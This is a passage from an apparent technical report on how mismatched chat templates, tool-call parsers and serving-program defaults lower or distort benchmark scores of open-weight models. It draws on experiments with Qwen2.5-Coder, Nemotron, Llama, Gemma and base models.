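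With vLLM's version of the official template, Llama called the wrong function on 22 of the 100 problems, though the calls were in a valid format. The strict setting, which limits the model to the available tools and their permitted arguments, reduced that to zero. The number of solved problems rose from 44 to 61, a gain too large to attribute to chance. As with Moonshot's Enforcer, the higher score reflects both the model and the constraint. It also depends on the server version, since vLLM's documentation in May 2026 still described the strict setting as accepted but ignored.

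### Recognized calls and solved tasks

Recovering nearly all of the calls from Qwen2.5-Coder 7B led to much smaller gains in completed tasks:

| Test | Tasks with a recognized call, before and after | Tasks solved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| BFCL, multi-turn part, 100 tasks | 0 → 98 | 0 → 19 |
| τ-bench retail, 115 tasks | 0 → 103 | 7 → 10 |
| Programming problems, 100 tasks | 0 → 84 | 53 → 62 |

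The multi-turn BFCL tasks depend on tools, so the model could solve none of them while the parser was missing its calls. Even after the repair, it failed 81 of the 100. The mismatch had hidden the model's own weakness on these tasks, so an evaluator who finds a broken parser should not assume that the model is strong.

On τ-bench, the three additional solved tasks could easily be due to chance. The model had solved seven tasks without a working tool call, presumably because the correct outcome was to leave the store's records unchanged. Wang and Sang used a small model to simulate the customer, so these scores are not comparable with published ones.

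The model could solve many of the programming problems without the tool, and it got 53 right on the first attempt in both set-ups. After the repair, it solved nine more by reading the results of failed tests and correcting its code. A repeat on 300 random problems gave a similar gain, from 160 to 178. Wang and Sang do not treat this gain as established, because it is not statistically significant after correcting for their 27 comparisons.

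The model solved even more problems when it did not have to use a tool-call format at all. Wang and Sang asked it to write its action as labeled plain text, which their own harness then parsed. It solved 74 of the 100 problems this way, compared with 62 with the matched template and parser, and it also did better on the 300 random problems. The prompt was different too, so the format may not explain the whole gain, but the result shows that the model could do better than its repaired score.

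### Training with a broken parser

Wang and Sang also trained the 7-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its code passed tests. Their two 150-step runs differed only in the parser. With the Hermes parser, the training software executed 10 tool calls, although 8,689 responses contained text that looked like one. With the repaired parser, it executed 16,844. This parser also accepted code blocks and bare JSON, which is probably why it worked without a new template.

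The extra practice with tools produced no measurable gain. One test ran each model's code automatically on 542 new problems and showed the model the results. The model trained with the broken parser solved 430, and the other solved 427. In another test, the models had to call the tool themselves. The two trained models each solved 248 problems, compared with 239 for the model before training, and each called the tool on only about 50 of the 542.

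The experiment included only one short training run with each parser, and the model could earn rewards without using the tool, so the result does not show that a broken parser is harmless in training. Evaluators sometimes train a model further to find out how much it can do, and they would then have two parsers to check. The training software in this experiment had its own parser, so correcting the one in vLLM would not have changed the training.

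### Nemotron's lost calls in AGIBenchmark

A parser that misses only some tool calls can still end most runs. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models on 24 invented tasks, such as booking a trip, matching invoices and fixing code. It ran each model 72 times under varying conditions, using Ollama, which handles tools differently from vLLM. NVIDIA's 4-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Nano completed none of its runs.

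In 64 of its runs, the last reply contained text but no recognized tool call, which ended the run under the benchmark's rules. In 60 of those, the text was a tool call in XML-like tags that this version of Ollama did not parse. NVIDIA lists a format with the same kind of tags for the Nemotron-Nano family, so the model may well have learned the format in training.

Ollama recognized a call in 202 of the model's 277 replies. But the benchmark's sample solutions take 10 to 18 calls, and the model averaged fewer than four replies per run. If it switched to the unrecognized format at random in 60 of 277 replies, or about 22%, it would have had a 9% chance of getting through 10 replies without switching and about a 1% chance of getting through 18. At that rate, a far more capable model would also have scored close to zero.

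The lost calls also raised one of Nemotron's scores. AGIBenchmark checks whether an agent breaks rules, for example by issuing the same refund twice. Nemotron had a perfect record in the standard version of the tasks because it had done too little to break any rules. In a test that counts harmful actions, a parser mismatch could make a model look safer than it is.

### Whether to keep the score or repair it

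Zhu and colleagues kept Nemotron's zeros and labeled them. They had decided before collecting any results that a reply without a tool call would end the run, and they explain that Nemotron's scores mostly reflect whether its format suits Ollama's parser. They also recalculated the benchmark's overall comparisons without Nemotron, and the results hardly changed.

A rule fixed in advance keeps evaluators from looking harder for excuses when a favored model does badly, and it prevents unwarranted repairs. Cohere's North Mini Code also completed none of the 24 standard tasks, and 53 of its runs ended in the same way, but its last replies were all ordinary text. Zhu and colleagues could tell the two cases apart only by reading the replies.

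The drawback is that Nemotron's zero appears in the main results table, where readers will naturally take it as a measure of ability. The score fairly reflects how the model performs with this version of Ollama, but it is of almost no use for judging what the model can do.

Zhu and colleagues could not have repaired the score from their saved records. Wang and Sang could rescore single BFCL calls because the call was the whole answer. In AGIBenchmark, a lost call came partway through a task and no tool ran after it, so the remaining steps never took place. Many of the lost calls also broke off after the tool's name or one argument, so a better parser could not have completed them.

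The alternative is to run the model again with a parser that reads both formats. This would have taken little machine time. The five smallest models took 35.6 machine-hours for all 360 of their runs, or about seven hours per model, although runs that no longer ended early would take longer. To avoid favoritism, an evaluator could rerun every model that had ended a run with an unparsed tool call, whatever its score. In AGIBenchmark, that rule would also have covered a model from Liquid AI that lost three runs this way.

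The best choice would have been to keep the original score as the planned result and publish the new one next to it. If a rerun is impossible, "not measured" is a more accurate entry than zero in a table of abilities, and an evaluator can still give bounds on the score.

A rerun might also have produced another zero. In *IntentKV*, Li, Lou and Li (2026) tested several models on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of long research questions. At first, Mistral-Small-3.2 failed on the second turn of every tool exchange because SGLang generated tool-call IDs that Mistral's software rejected. After they fixed this, the model called a tool correctly for a short question but made no calls on the benchmark's questions, even when they ordered it to search in the prompt. They tried only three questions, so this is weak evidence about the model, but the ID fault can no longer explain the zero.

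GLM-4-9B, another model in the same comparison, wrote tool calls in its own format, but SGLang's parser was built for later GLM models. Li and colleagues did not fix this mismatch. In their table, Qwen2.5-Coder and GLM-4-9B both average 0.0 tool calls per question.

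## Four local serving programs given the same tool request

A model can also score zero without ever running. Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model*, set out to measure how often small models on local servers write a usable tool call. With their default set-up, Phi-3 and Gemma-3 scored zero because Ollama rejected every request before either model generated a token.

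Tang and Zheng ran nine local models: five sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, Llama-3.2-3B, Phi-3-mini and two sizes of Gemma-3. They also ran DeepSeek V4 Flash through a cloud service as a strong reference. Each model attempted eight instances of a task that needs several tool calls. The main measure, protocol fidelity, is the share of a model's turns that contain a readable call to a tool that exists. It excludes turns in which no reply arrived, and it doesn't measure whether the call was sensible or the task was solved.

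### Rejected before the model runs

The harness sends tool definitions in the request's `tools` field. Ollama accepts or rejects that field according to a fixed flag in each model's template. It accepted the field for Qwen2.5-Coder, which wrote its calls as plain text, and for Llama-3.2, whose calls came back in structured form. For Phi-3 and Gemma-3, it returned a "does not support tools" error.

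This check makes sense because an error is more useful than a prompt with no tool definitions, which is what DeepSeek-Coder received.

The harness then retried, gave up and saved the sentence "Failed to get response after multiple retries." as though the model had written it, without recording the type of error. A program that counts tool calls in the saved conversation would treat this as a prose answer and report 0%. Tang and Zheng could separate the rejections from real replies only by searching for that sentence.

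They make this claim only about the harness they used, an extension of LOCA-bench. BFCL's software, for example, records server errors separately. The list of rejected models is also specific to Ollama 0.30.8 and could change in the next release.

The flag did not reliably indicate what the models could do. When Tang and Zheng described the tools in the prompt instead, every non-empty turn from Gemma-3-4B was a valid call. The model then usually stopped responding, and about half of its turns were empty. Its fidelity is therefore 100% if empty turns are excluded and about 50% if they are counted.

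### What each program did

Tang and Zheng sent the same request to three other serving programs. "Text" means the program accepted the request and returned the model's output as ordinary text, and "structured" means it returned a tool call the harness could run.

| Model | Ollama | llama.cpp | vLLM, default settings | SGLang, default settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B | Text | Text | Rejected | Text |
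| Llama-3.2-3B | Structured | Structured | Not tested | Not tested |
| Phi-3-mini | Rejected | Text | Rejected | Text |
| Gemma-3-270m | Rejected | Text | Not tested | Not tested |

Ollama and llama.cpp loaded identical weight files, so the difference between them on Phi-3 and Gemma-3 can't come from the models. The vLLM and SGLang tests used the original, uncompressed releases and covered only two small models.

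vLLM's rejection has a different cause from Ollama's. Unless the user turns on automatic tool choice and names a parser at launch, vLLM rejects any request of this kind, whatever the model. After Tang and Zheng supplied both settings, with the Hermes parser, neither model produced a recognized call. Qwen2.5-Coder wrote its call in a code block, the same mismatch that Wang and Sang measured, and Phi-3 wrote prose.

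Phi-3's prose reply is a reason to read the llama.cpp column with caution too. A server can accept a request and still render a prompt that leaves out the tools. The llama.cpp result proves that the models ran, but only the rendered prompts would show whether they included the tools.

### Describing the tools in the prompt

Tang and Zheng compared three ways of offering the tools. The first, the harness's default, used only the `tools` field. The second kept the field and added a plain-text list of the tools, the permitted names and an exact JSON format for calls. The third used only the text. The table gives the average fidelity over the eight instances.

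| Model | Field only | Field and text | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B | 0% | 35% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 38% | 58% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 23% | 82% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 59% | 89% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 60% | 80% | 92% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60% | 82% | 44% |
| Phi-3-mini | Rejected | Not possible | 38% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Rejected | Not possible | 100% |
| Gemma-3-270m | Rejected | Not possible | 38% |

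Adding the text to the field raised fidelity by 20 to 59 points for all six models that Ollama accepted. Much of their apparent inability under the default was therefore due to a lack of clear format instructions. The text listed the permitted tool names, which guards against invented tools, and a sparser description might have helped less.

Llama-3.2 did worst with text alone. Tang and Zheng suggest this is because the model has real support for structured calls, which the text protocol doesn't use. That is plausible, but eight instances is a small sample. For Phi-3's 38%, the 95% confidence interval runs from 12% to 75%, and a drop from 60% to 44% is well within that kind of noise. The fall from 82% is more persuasive. Further tests with text alone gave mixed results. Llama's fidelity was 12% on a second task, over just five turns, but it wrote a valid call on all six problems from HumanEval,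 a coding benchmark. HumanEval required only one call per problem, so the harm may appear only in longer exchanges.

This makes a fair comparison harder to design. Tang and Zheng recommend using one fixed interface to compare models under a standard protocol, and fully describing the server's configuration when testing a model and server together. But text alone was the only interface that all nine local models could use, and it seems to have put Llama at a disadvantage.

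### Pooled turns and whole instances

An evaluator can average fidelity by pooling the turns from all eight instances and taking the share of turns that are valid, or by calculating that share for each instance and averaging the eight results. For Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B with text alone, the first method gives 85% and the second 34%.

The model failed within one or two turns on seven of the instances. On the eighth, it repeated valid calls in a loop for 41 turns. A simplified version of this pattern comes close to both figures:

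| Instances | Turns in each | Valid calls in each | Fidelity of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 41 | 100% |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The pool contains 44 valid calls in 51 turns, or 86%. The average over instances is (100 + 3 × 50 + 4 × 0) / 8, or 31%. Pooling weights each instance by its length, and the single loop accounts for 41 of the 51 turns. The pooled rate minus the average over instances equals the covariance between length and fidelity, divided by the mean length. The two methods agree when long and short runs have the same fidelity on average, and they diverge when one long run is unlike the rest.

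The largest gap between pooled and by-instance fidelity in the study is 56 points, for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with the `tools` field alone (79% pooled, 23% by instance). The choice of measure can also reverse a conclusion. For the 14-billion-parameter model, adding the text list raised fidelity from 60% to 80% by instance but lowered it from 74% to 71% in the pool. Tang and Zheng switch to the pooled ranking when they name Llama-3.2, Phi-3 and Gemma-3-270m as the three lowest scorers with text alone, although the smallest Qwen scores lowest by instance.

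Averaging by instance is better here because the turns within a run are not independent. If a model gets stuck in a loop and repeats one mistake 41 times, counting each repetition as a new success makes the result look better and more certain than it is. Eight instances still give very wide intervals. An earlier pilot with three instances showed a clean trend, which disappeared when Tang and Zheng ran eight.

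### Forcing every call to be valid

Constrained decoding prevents malformed calls. At each step, the server removes every token that would break a set format, and the model chooses from those that remain. Tang and Zheng used Ollama's version with a JSON format that required the tool's name to come from the list of available tools. All nine local models then wrote a valid call in eight out of eight single-step trials, including the smallest, Gemma-3-270m, which had managed none on HumanEval. A valid call produced this way is therefore not evidence of a model's ability.

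In full runs, the weaker models could not stop because the format allowed only tool calls, which left them no way to write a final answer. Some runs continued for 600 to 900 turns, and Tang and Zheng cut off the smallest Qwen model after 869 turns. With a turn limit, these runs would have appeared in the results as timeouts.

A server can also apply the constraint more selectively. When a request lets the model choose whether to call a tool, llama.cpp's *chat.cpp*, in a copy from April 2026, applies the grammar for several model families only after the model writes the marker that opens a tool call. Until then the model writes freely, so it can still finish with an ordinary answer. This wouldn't fix Qwen2.5-Coder's code blocks, though, because a call without the marker never activates the grammar.

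Forced calls can also conflict with a model's own format. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Jain, 2026) describes several months of running coding agents on open-weight models. On SGLang, requiring a tool call interfered with parsing gpt-oss-120b's Harmony format, so Jain had to change those requests back to automatic tool choice.

### When a program finds no template

The server had some template in all of Tang and Zheng's tests. Without one, software can stop with an error, substitute ChatML, or join the messages as plain text.

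Transformers used to provide default chat templates. An older edition of Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* shows the default for BlenderBot, an early chat model. This template mostly put spaces between messages, producing a single run of text with no speaker labels. That may have suited BlenderBot, but a model trained with role markers would have received no direct indication of who was speaking.

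Hugging Face has since removed the default chat templates, and rendering without a template now raises an error. A user reported getting this error from the documentation's BlenderBot example in the forum thread *Chat_template is not set & throwing error*. The reply explained that the defaults had "led to various issues".

vLLM behaves in nearly the same way. According to vLLM's *Online Serving*, every chat request to a model without a template ends in an error. The code of version 0.15 contains an exception. vLLM looks first for a template that the user supplied, then for one stored with the model's processor (the component that prepares text and images together), then for the tokenizer's. If all three are missing, it checks a short list of built-in substitutes. In an older version, vLLM had substitutes for seven model types, most of them models that read images. For the first Qwen models,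 it used ChatML if the name ended in "-Chat" and a "basic" template otherwise. The only notice is a single informational line in the log.

vLLM skips the processor's template when a request includes tools. If the processor and the tokenizer have different templates, a plain chat test and an agent run on the same server will use different formats, and the chat test will reveal nothing about the one that matters.

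llama.cpp is the most permissive of the three. If the model file has no template, it uses ChatML, and the code that makes the substitution logs no warning. This version of ChatML writes only each message's role and content. Suppose a model without a template faces the earlier task of counting the lines in notes.txt. The template would omit the tool definition. At the next step, it would render the model's call as an empty assistant turn, followed by a turn labeled "tool" that contained 42. llama.cpp does warn about templates that support tool calls but don't describe the tools. ChatML supports neither, so it wouldn't set off that warning.

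ChatML may not suit the model even in plain chat. An earlier change to llama.cpp, *tool-call*, excluded Gemma-2 from its ChatML tests because Gemma-2's turns are labelled "model", not "assistant". At that time, llama.cpp also switched to ChatML when a template existed but could not be parsed. By April 2026, it stopped with an error instead. However, some models have a second template for requests with tools. If that one is broken, llama.cpp logs the fault and uses the ordinary template, which affects only agents and other users of tools.

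A template can also load correctly and be useless. One test in the same change uses "This is not a chat template, it is" as the template, with "blue" as the expected continuation. Any plain text is valid Jinja, so the server accepts it, discards the conversation and has the model continue the sentence.

### Loud and silent failures

These outcomes differ greatly in how likely an evaluator is to notice them. The table ranks them from the most obvious to the least.

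| What happens | What the evaluator sees | Where the cause is visible |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers or vLLM finds no template and has no substitute | An error and no score | In the error itself |
| Ollama rejects tools for one model | An error, or 0% if the harness discards it | In the server's response |
| The server returns a call as ordinary text | No tool calls, and often a score near zero | In the model's raw replies |
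| vLLM uses a built-in substitute, or llama.cpp ignores a broken tool template | A believable score | In one line of the server log |
| llama.cpp substitutes ChatML | A believable score | In the rendered prompt |

An error usually only delays an evaluation, so the faults that affect published scores are mostly the ones nobody noticed. Suppose one fault turns a true score of 70% into 0%, but evaluators catch it 99 times in 100. On average, it lowers published scores by 0.7 points. If another fault lowers 70% to 55% and evaluators catch it one time in ten, it lowers published scores by 13.5 points on average. These rates are invented, but the smaller fault would lower published scores more under any similar assumptions.

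Evaluators' expectations also affect whether they investigate a score of 0%. Someone would read the logs if a leading model scored 0%, but many evaluators would find that score believable for a model as small as Phi-3-mini.

Later steps can hide an explicit error. Ollama rejected the request explicitly, but the harness saved the rejection as a reply. An error about a missing template can also lead someone to guess which template to use. In *Which chat template?*, yaronr reported vLLM's error for a modified model, and the answer was to use the original model's template. That was probably right, but if the modification had changed the format, the original template would have cleared the error and sent the model prompts in the wrong format.

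Jain's records give some idea of how common quiet failures are in daily use. Of 2,816 logged turns, 74 (2.6%) came back empty, slightly above the 2% loss rate in the earlier example of a 50-call run. In another 44, the output stream failed partway. Jain had to change the software between the agent and the server so that such failures appeared as errors rather than normal endings with no text.

Separately, 144 of 492 requests to Gemma 4 that included tools ended without a recognized call. Many were probably proper final answers, but the count alone doesn't show how many were lost calls. Jain found eight distinct outputs that began with a garbled form of Gemma's tool-call marker and produced no recognized call. The records are private and come from one person's work, so the rates may not hold elsewhere.

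### Contract tests on 20 repositories

Some template faults can be detected without running a model. *Contract tests for tool-calling chat templates*, a web tool with reference results from August 19, 2026, covers 20 model repositories. It loaded templates from 18 of them and found nine failures of a required contract. A required contract is a rule about inputs that the documentation states or a maintainer has confirmed. One template can break several rules, so the nine failures may come from fewer than nine templates. Like ChatLint, the tool also warns about lesser risks.

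| Contract | What it demands |
|---|---|
| Canonical inputs | The template accepts a call's arguments as a dictionary, the documented form, and handles equivalent ways of writing a message's content |
| Preservation | Function names, arguments, parallel calls and tool results all survive rendering |
| Cross-engine | The template also works in JavaScript, and the test flags anything that only Python's version of Jinja supports |
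| Revision evidence | Each result includes a checksum of the template and the exact revision of the repository |

DeepSeek-V3's original template breaks the first of these. According to the documentation for TRL, Hugging Face's library for further training of models, the template joins the arguments to the surrounding text as a string, so it crashes when they arrive as a dictionary. TRL supplies a corrected copy. K2's launch template left out the model's past calls, so it would have failed the preservation test.

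Different kinds of fault can cause the same crash. In November 2025, hksdpc255 (2025) reported that the official template for MiniMax-M2 failed on tool calls in llama.cpp, and said this was because llama.cpp's engine lacked two Jinja features. A llama.cpp developer replied that the engine supported both, and thought it more likely that the arguments had arrived as a string when the template expected a dictionary. If so, the crash came from the input rather than from a difference between engines.

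The contract tests use no model weights, so they take little enough compute to run on every new revision, but they can't detect a model that doesn't follow its own template, such as Qwen2.5-Coder.

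## Tests in which leaving out the template did no harm or helped

In several experiments, a model scored as well without its chat template as with it, or better. Nearly all of these experiments used single questions rather than agentic tasks, and the result often depended on how the test collected and graded the answers.

### IFEval and the Open LLM Leaderboard

Hugging Face's *Evaluations with Chat Formats* (2024) describes an early comparison that clearly favored templates. The comparison covered seven chat models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on IFEval. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a title in double square brackets.

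Every model scored higher with its template. Zephyr-7b-beta gained the most, 39 points, but still came last. Nous-Hermes-2-Mixtral came first with about 63%. The 95% confidence intervals ranged from about ±2.75 to ±4.25 points, so Zephyr's gain is too large to be due to chance.

IFEval is unusually favorable to templates because it tests how well a model follows a user's requests in a chat. The test also allowed replies of up to 1,280 tokens and set no stop sequence. A model that failed to end its turn after answering could have broken a word limit that its answer had met. According to the article, the gains probably would not carry over to every benchmark.

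Later in 2024, Hugging Face added chat templates to its Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that had by then covered more than 7,500 models. Some users' models then scored lower. In *Model benchmarks degraded after re-evaluation*, Etherll reported that a model based on Qwen2.5-7B did much worse with its template and asked the maintainers to undo the change. The maintainers replied that a model released with a template should normally run with it. They added that the leaderboard kept only the latest result, whether or not that run had used a template, and that they planned to distinguish the two kinds of run.

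Etherll gave no scores, so the size of the drop is unknown. The model's name suggests that Etherll made it by merging the weights of other models, which may have made it worse at handling the chat format. Similarly, a base model's files sometimes include a template, but this doesn't prove that the model was trained to use it.

The leaderboard's template runs also changed the layout of the worked examples that some benchmarks put before each question. In pankajmathur's *State of Open LLM Leaderboard v2 evals and Reproduciblity Issues*, a user asked to resubmit a model without the template. A maintainer noticed that the user's own command lacked a setting that turns each worked example into a separate exchange between user and assistant. The leaderboard used this setting for all chat models, according to a maintainer's reply in djstrong's *Add fewshot_as_multiturn column*. The old plain-text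 scores and the new scores therefore came from runs that differed in both the layout of the examples and the use of the template.

Wordy answers may explain some of the drops in score. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* reports that chat models sometimes scored far below their base versions on MATH, a set of competition problems, apparently because they wrote too much. The first leaderboard penalized wordiness more directly on GSM8K, where the software stopped reading at a colon. Several models, mostly from the developer 01-ai, scored zero on GSM8K but later did well on the harder MATH problems.

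### Mathematics in 50 tokens

Templates did worst in a test from *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues, 2026), which studies whether a model answers better when it skips or repeats some of its layers. The researchers needed a reliable prompt for mathematics questions. On a sample of 200 questions, all six models they tried scored lower with the template than without it.

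The model was told to give only the final answer, in a LaTeX box, and could write at most 50 tokens. The prompt included one worked example, "What is 1+1?", followed by the word "Answer" and a boxed 2. The real question followed, also ending with "Answer". Without a template, the model only had to continue the pattern. The template put both the example and the question inside a single user message, after which the model began a new reply. Chat models often open a reply with an explanation, and 50 tokens leave room for only a sentence or two before the box.

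Westerhoff and colleagues also ran tests on 10,000 questions, and these larger tests included four prompts that used the template in other ways. The table shows results from the 200-question sample next to those from the larger tests, including the best of the four prompts for each model.

| Model | 200 questions, no template | 200 questions, template | 10,000 questions, no template | 10,000 questions, best template prompt |
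|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 22.5% | 7.0% | 19.3% | 15.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 22.0% | 20.0% | 22.6% | 22.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.0% | 36.5% | 37.0% | 35.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.0% | 33.5% | 33.7% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.0% | 1.0% | 34.8% | 51.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20.5% | 2.5% | 19.2% | 19.3% |

With the template, Qwen3-8B lost one question in the small sample and Qwen2.5-3B lost four, which could easily be chance. Qwen3-32B fell from 80 correct answers to two. But in the larger test, Qwen3-32B did best with a template when the worked example was formatted as a separate exchange, with the boxed 2 as the assistant's reply. That change also eliminated Llama's 18-point loss, so the template was not harmful in itself to either model.

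The larger comparison doesn't isolate the template's effect, because the prompt wording and grading software also differed. Taking the best of four prompts also favors the template slightly. Even so, with the template, none of the six models scored more than four points below its plain-text score, and Qwen3-32B scored far above it.

Missing boxes account for many of the lowest scores. With a template and no worked example, Qwen3-8B scored 5.1%, and 91.2% of its answers had no box. When the researchers wrote the beginning of the reply for the model, every answer had a box and the score rose to 31.6%. Prompts without a template could fail in the same way. With neither a template nor the worked example, Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.1%, and adding "What is 1+1?" raised its score to 22.6%.

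The 50-token limit also makes these scores a poor measure of ability. On the second-hardest of five groups of questions, Qwen3-32B without a template scored 16.6% with a limit of 50 tokens and 70.6% with a limit of 1,024. An agent can usually use far more than 50 tokens to reason before it acts.

### Trivia without a written answer

*When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (Mosolova and Seddah, 2026) uses a benchmark of 3,300 multiple-choice questions in each of six languages. The software calculates the probability the model assigns to each of the four options as a continuation of the question, and takes the most probable as its answer. The model doesn't write anything, so there is no answer to extract from its output. The prompt contains no worked examples, and guessing would score 25%.

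Mosolova and Seddah ran 30 open-weight models without templates, because some had none, and then reran the 27 that did have one. In French, those 27 models averaged 52% in both conditions. But the average conceals large changes in both directions, with 15 models scoring higher with the template, 11 lower and one the same. These are some of the French results:

| Model | Without template | With template | Change in points |
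|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 39% | 50% | +11 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66% | 75% | +9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49% | 57% | +8 |
| ALIA-40B | 65% | 65% | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 66% | 63% | −3 |
| Apertus-70B | 67% | 57% | −10 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43% | 32% | −11 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 50% | 35% | −15 |

Each score has a margin of error of about two points, so the larger changes are real. They also change the ranking. Qwen3.5-27B and Llama-3.1-8B scored almost the same without templates, but Llama led by 22 points with them.

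Mosolova and Seddah don't explain why individual models' scores changed. The Qwen models' template may make them likely to start a reply with reasoning. A bare answer such as "Rome" would then be improbable whether or not it was correct, and comparing the probabilities of the options would mean little. The template presumably didn't reduce the 27-billion-parameter model's knowledge, so its 35% probably reflects a scoring method that suits the template badly.

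### Gemma in a borrowed format

A model can score higher with another model's format than with its own. *CaLLM* (2026) compares Gemma 3's official chat format with Alpaca, a plain-text layout from an early instruction-following model, on two collections of tasks, TRACE-8 and CITB-19. On TRACE-8, Gemma averaged 0.31 with the Alpaca format and 0.21 with its own. Its own format fell furthest behind on tasks that need a strictly structured answer, such as completing Python code. On CITB-19, the formats were almost equal, at 0.34 and 0.35. Gemma's own format did better on tasks that ask for a choice or a label and worse on those that ask for longer text.

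The model's conversational habits are a likely cause of the TRACE-8 result. *Improving Instruct Models for Free* (İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) points out that training a model to follow instructions can make it too conversational or verbose, and can weaken its ability to learn from examples in the prompt. A chat template may bring out those habits more than plain text does. A benchmark that compares the reply with a short reference answer would then penalize a correct answer that opens with a friendly introduction.

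A test in which models screened job applicants had the opposite result. According to *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026), official templates raised the share of valid outputs from 62% to 78% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 32% to 55% for Llama-3.2-3B and from 29% to 58% for Gemma-2-2B. With the template, however, Gemma's decisions changed in 46% of cases when only the presentation of a resume changed, compared with 36% without it.

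### Base models as agents

The best evidence that an agent can work without a template comes from models that never had one. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines how well base models handle agentic tasks before any chat training. Ordinary harnesses often produced malformed runs with these models, so the researchers presented each task as a document for the model to continue.

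The document is a log of an agent's work. Each step has a Markdown heading for the agent's thinking, then a command between XML tags. The harness stops the model at the closing tag, runs the command, adds the output between another pair of tags and lets the model continue.

Two further aids keep the run going. The log begins with the first three steps of another model's attempt at the same task, which show the format and may also inspect useful files. If the model repeats a command without progress or tries to submit before it has edited anything, the harness gives one short hint for each problem and ends the run if that problem recurs.

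Qin and colleagues tested six base models this way. Each score is the average success rate over eight attempts at every task, except in the third column, where a task counts as solved if any attempt succeeded. SWE-agent and OpenHands are harnesses for the same coding tasks.

| Base model | SWE-bench Verified, SWE-agent | SWE-agent, any of eight | SWE-bench Verified, OpenHands | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | BrowseComp-Plus |
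|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5 | 37.7% | 59.4% | 37.5% | 25.8% | 29.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 34.2% | 56.2% | 39.2% | 26.7% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.9% | 46.6% | 33.0% | 19.8% | 20.5% |
| GLM-4.5 | 16.0% | 41.4% | 19.7% | 16.0% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.4% | 24.2% | 4.0% | 13.8% | 17.4% |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 7.1% | 23.0% | 4.7% | 12.5% | 14.6% |

The best of these models fixed more than a third of the software problems without any chat training. The choice of log format mattered a great deal, however. Qin and colleagues compared four formats on 100 of the coding tasks, with three attempts at each:

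| Log format | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | MiMo-V2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| JSON | 4.3% | 14.7% |
| Markdown | 21.7% | 30.7% |
| XML | 27.0% | 38.0% |
| Markdown and XML | 33.0% | 42.0% |

With only 100 tasks, the mixed format's lead over plain XML could be chance, but the gap between JSON and the other formats is too large for that. Testing Qwen only with JSON would have made it look almost incapable of the tasks, and someone inventing a tool format might choose JSON because so many official formats use it.

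Beginning the log with three steps also raised the scores, from 24% to 33% for Qwen and from 28% to 42% for MiMo. Using steps from a different model changed the scores by at most three points. Qin and colleagues stopped at three steps because some longer openings revealed part of the solution.

They also tracked one of their own models through several stages of training. In the second stage, the share of valid tool calls rose from 80% to 97%, but the model still solved only 10% of the tasks. In the third, which added records of agents at work and longer documents, its success rate rose to 27% while its tool calls stayed about as reliable. A model can therefore score low because of its own limited ability even when the format causes almost no errors.

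### What an invented format would measure

An evaluator who doesn't know a chat model's template could use this method. It would probably reveal some of the model's ability, since the model learned much of what it knows before its chat training. Qwen2.5-Coder also solved more programming problems when Wang and Sang let it write its actions as labeled plain text than when it used a matched template and parser.

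Chat training could also interfere with continuing the log. A model trained long enough on one tool-call syntax may revert to it midway or end its turn too early. In Tang and Zheng's tests, Llama-3.2-3B wrote fewer valid calls when the tools appeared only as text in the prompt.

Qin and colleagues did not run any chat model in their log format, so they did not measure how much that format lowers a chat model's score. They tested the chat versions of two models in the ordinary SWE-agent harness. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 49.4%, compared with 34.2% for its base version, and MiMo-V2.5 scored 74.0%, compared with 37.7% for its base version. These differences reflect both further training and a different format, and Qin and colleagues present them only descriptively. Running the chat versions in the log format would have begun to separate the two effects.

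If the model completes a task in an invented format, and the opening steps did not give away the solution, the weights can do that task with the help the model was given. Failure is much weaker evidence about the model's ability, because the format may have caused it. The score also can't be compared with the scores of models that ran in their own templates, without three steps of another model's work or hints about repeated commands.

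### From one answer to a long run

The single-question results may not hold for agents. The models wrote no text in the trivia test and at most 50 tokens in the mathematics test. Neither test included a tool result or a second turn that depended on the first, and many of the template faults in this report occurred in those parts of a conversation. The multi-turn tool-calling comparison by Liu and colleagues is closer to agentic work, and in it three Qwen models did about 6–8% better with their own template.

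That result doesn't guarantee that an official or recommended template will help a particular agent. vLLM's recommended template for Mistral, for example, made errors far more common in Wang and Sang's test.

Small differences in single answers can also compound over a long run, as lost calls do. If an agent's tool calls were valid as often as Llama-3.1-8B's outputs in the resume test, and one invalid call ended the run, the agent would complete ten calls 8.4% of the time with the template and 0.9% without it. A trivia score can't be used to estimate such harm or benefit, because the model never had to produce a call.

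## What government and independent evaluators disclosed

Policymakers rely on a small number of public evaluations to judge what open-weight models can do and how far they trail the best closed ones. These evaluations come from the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and independent groups. None of six such reports from June 2025 to July 2026 mentions a chat template, and none gives evidence that a template fault lowered a score.

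The reports do disclose other parts of their set-ups, and those details narrow down which faults could have gone unnoticed.

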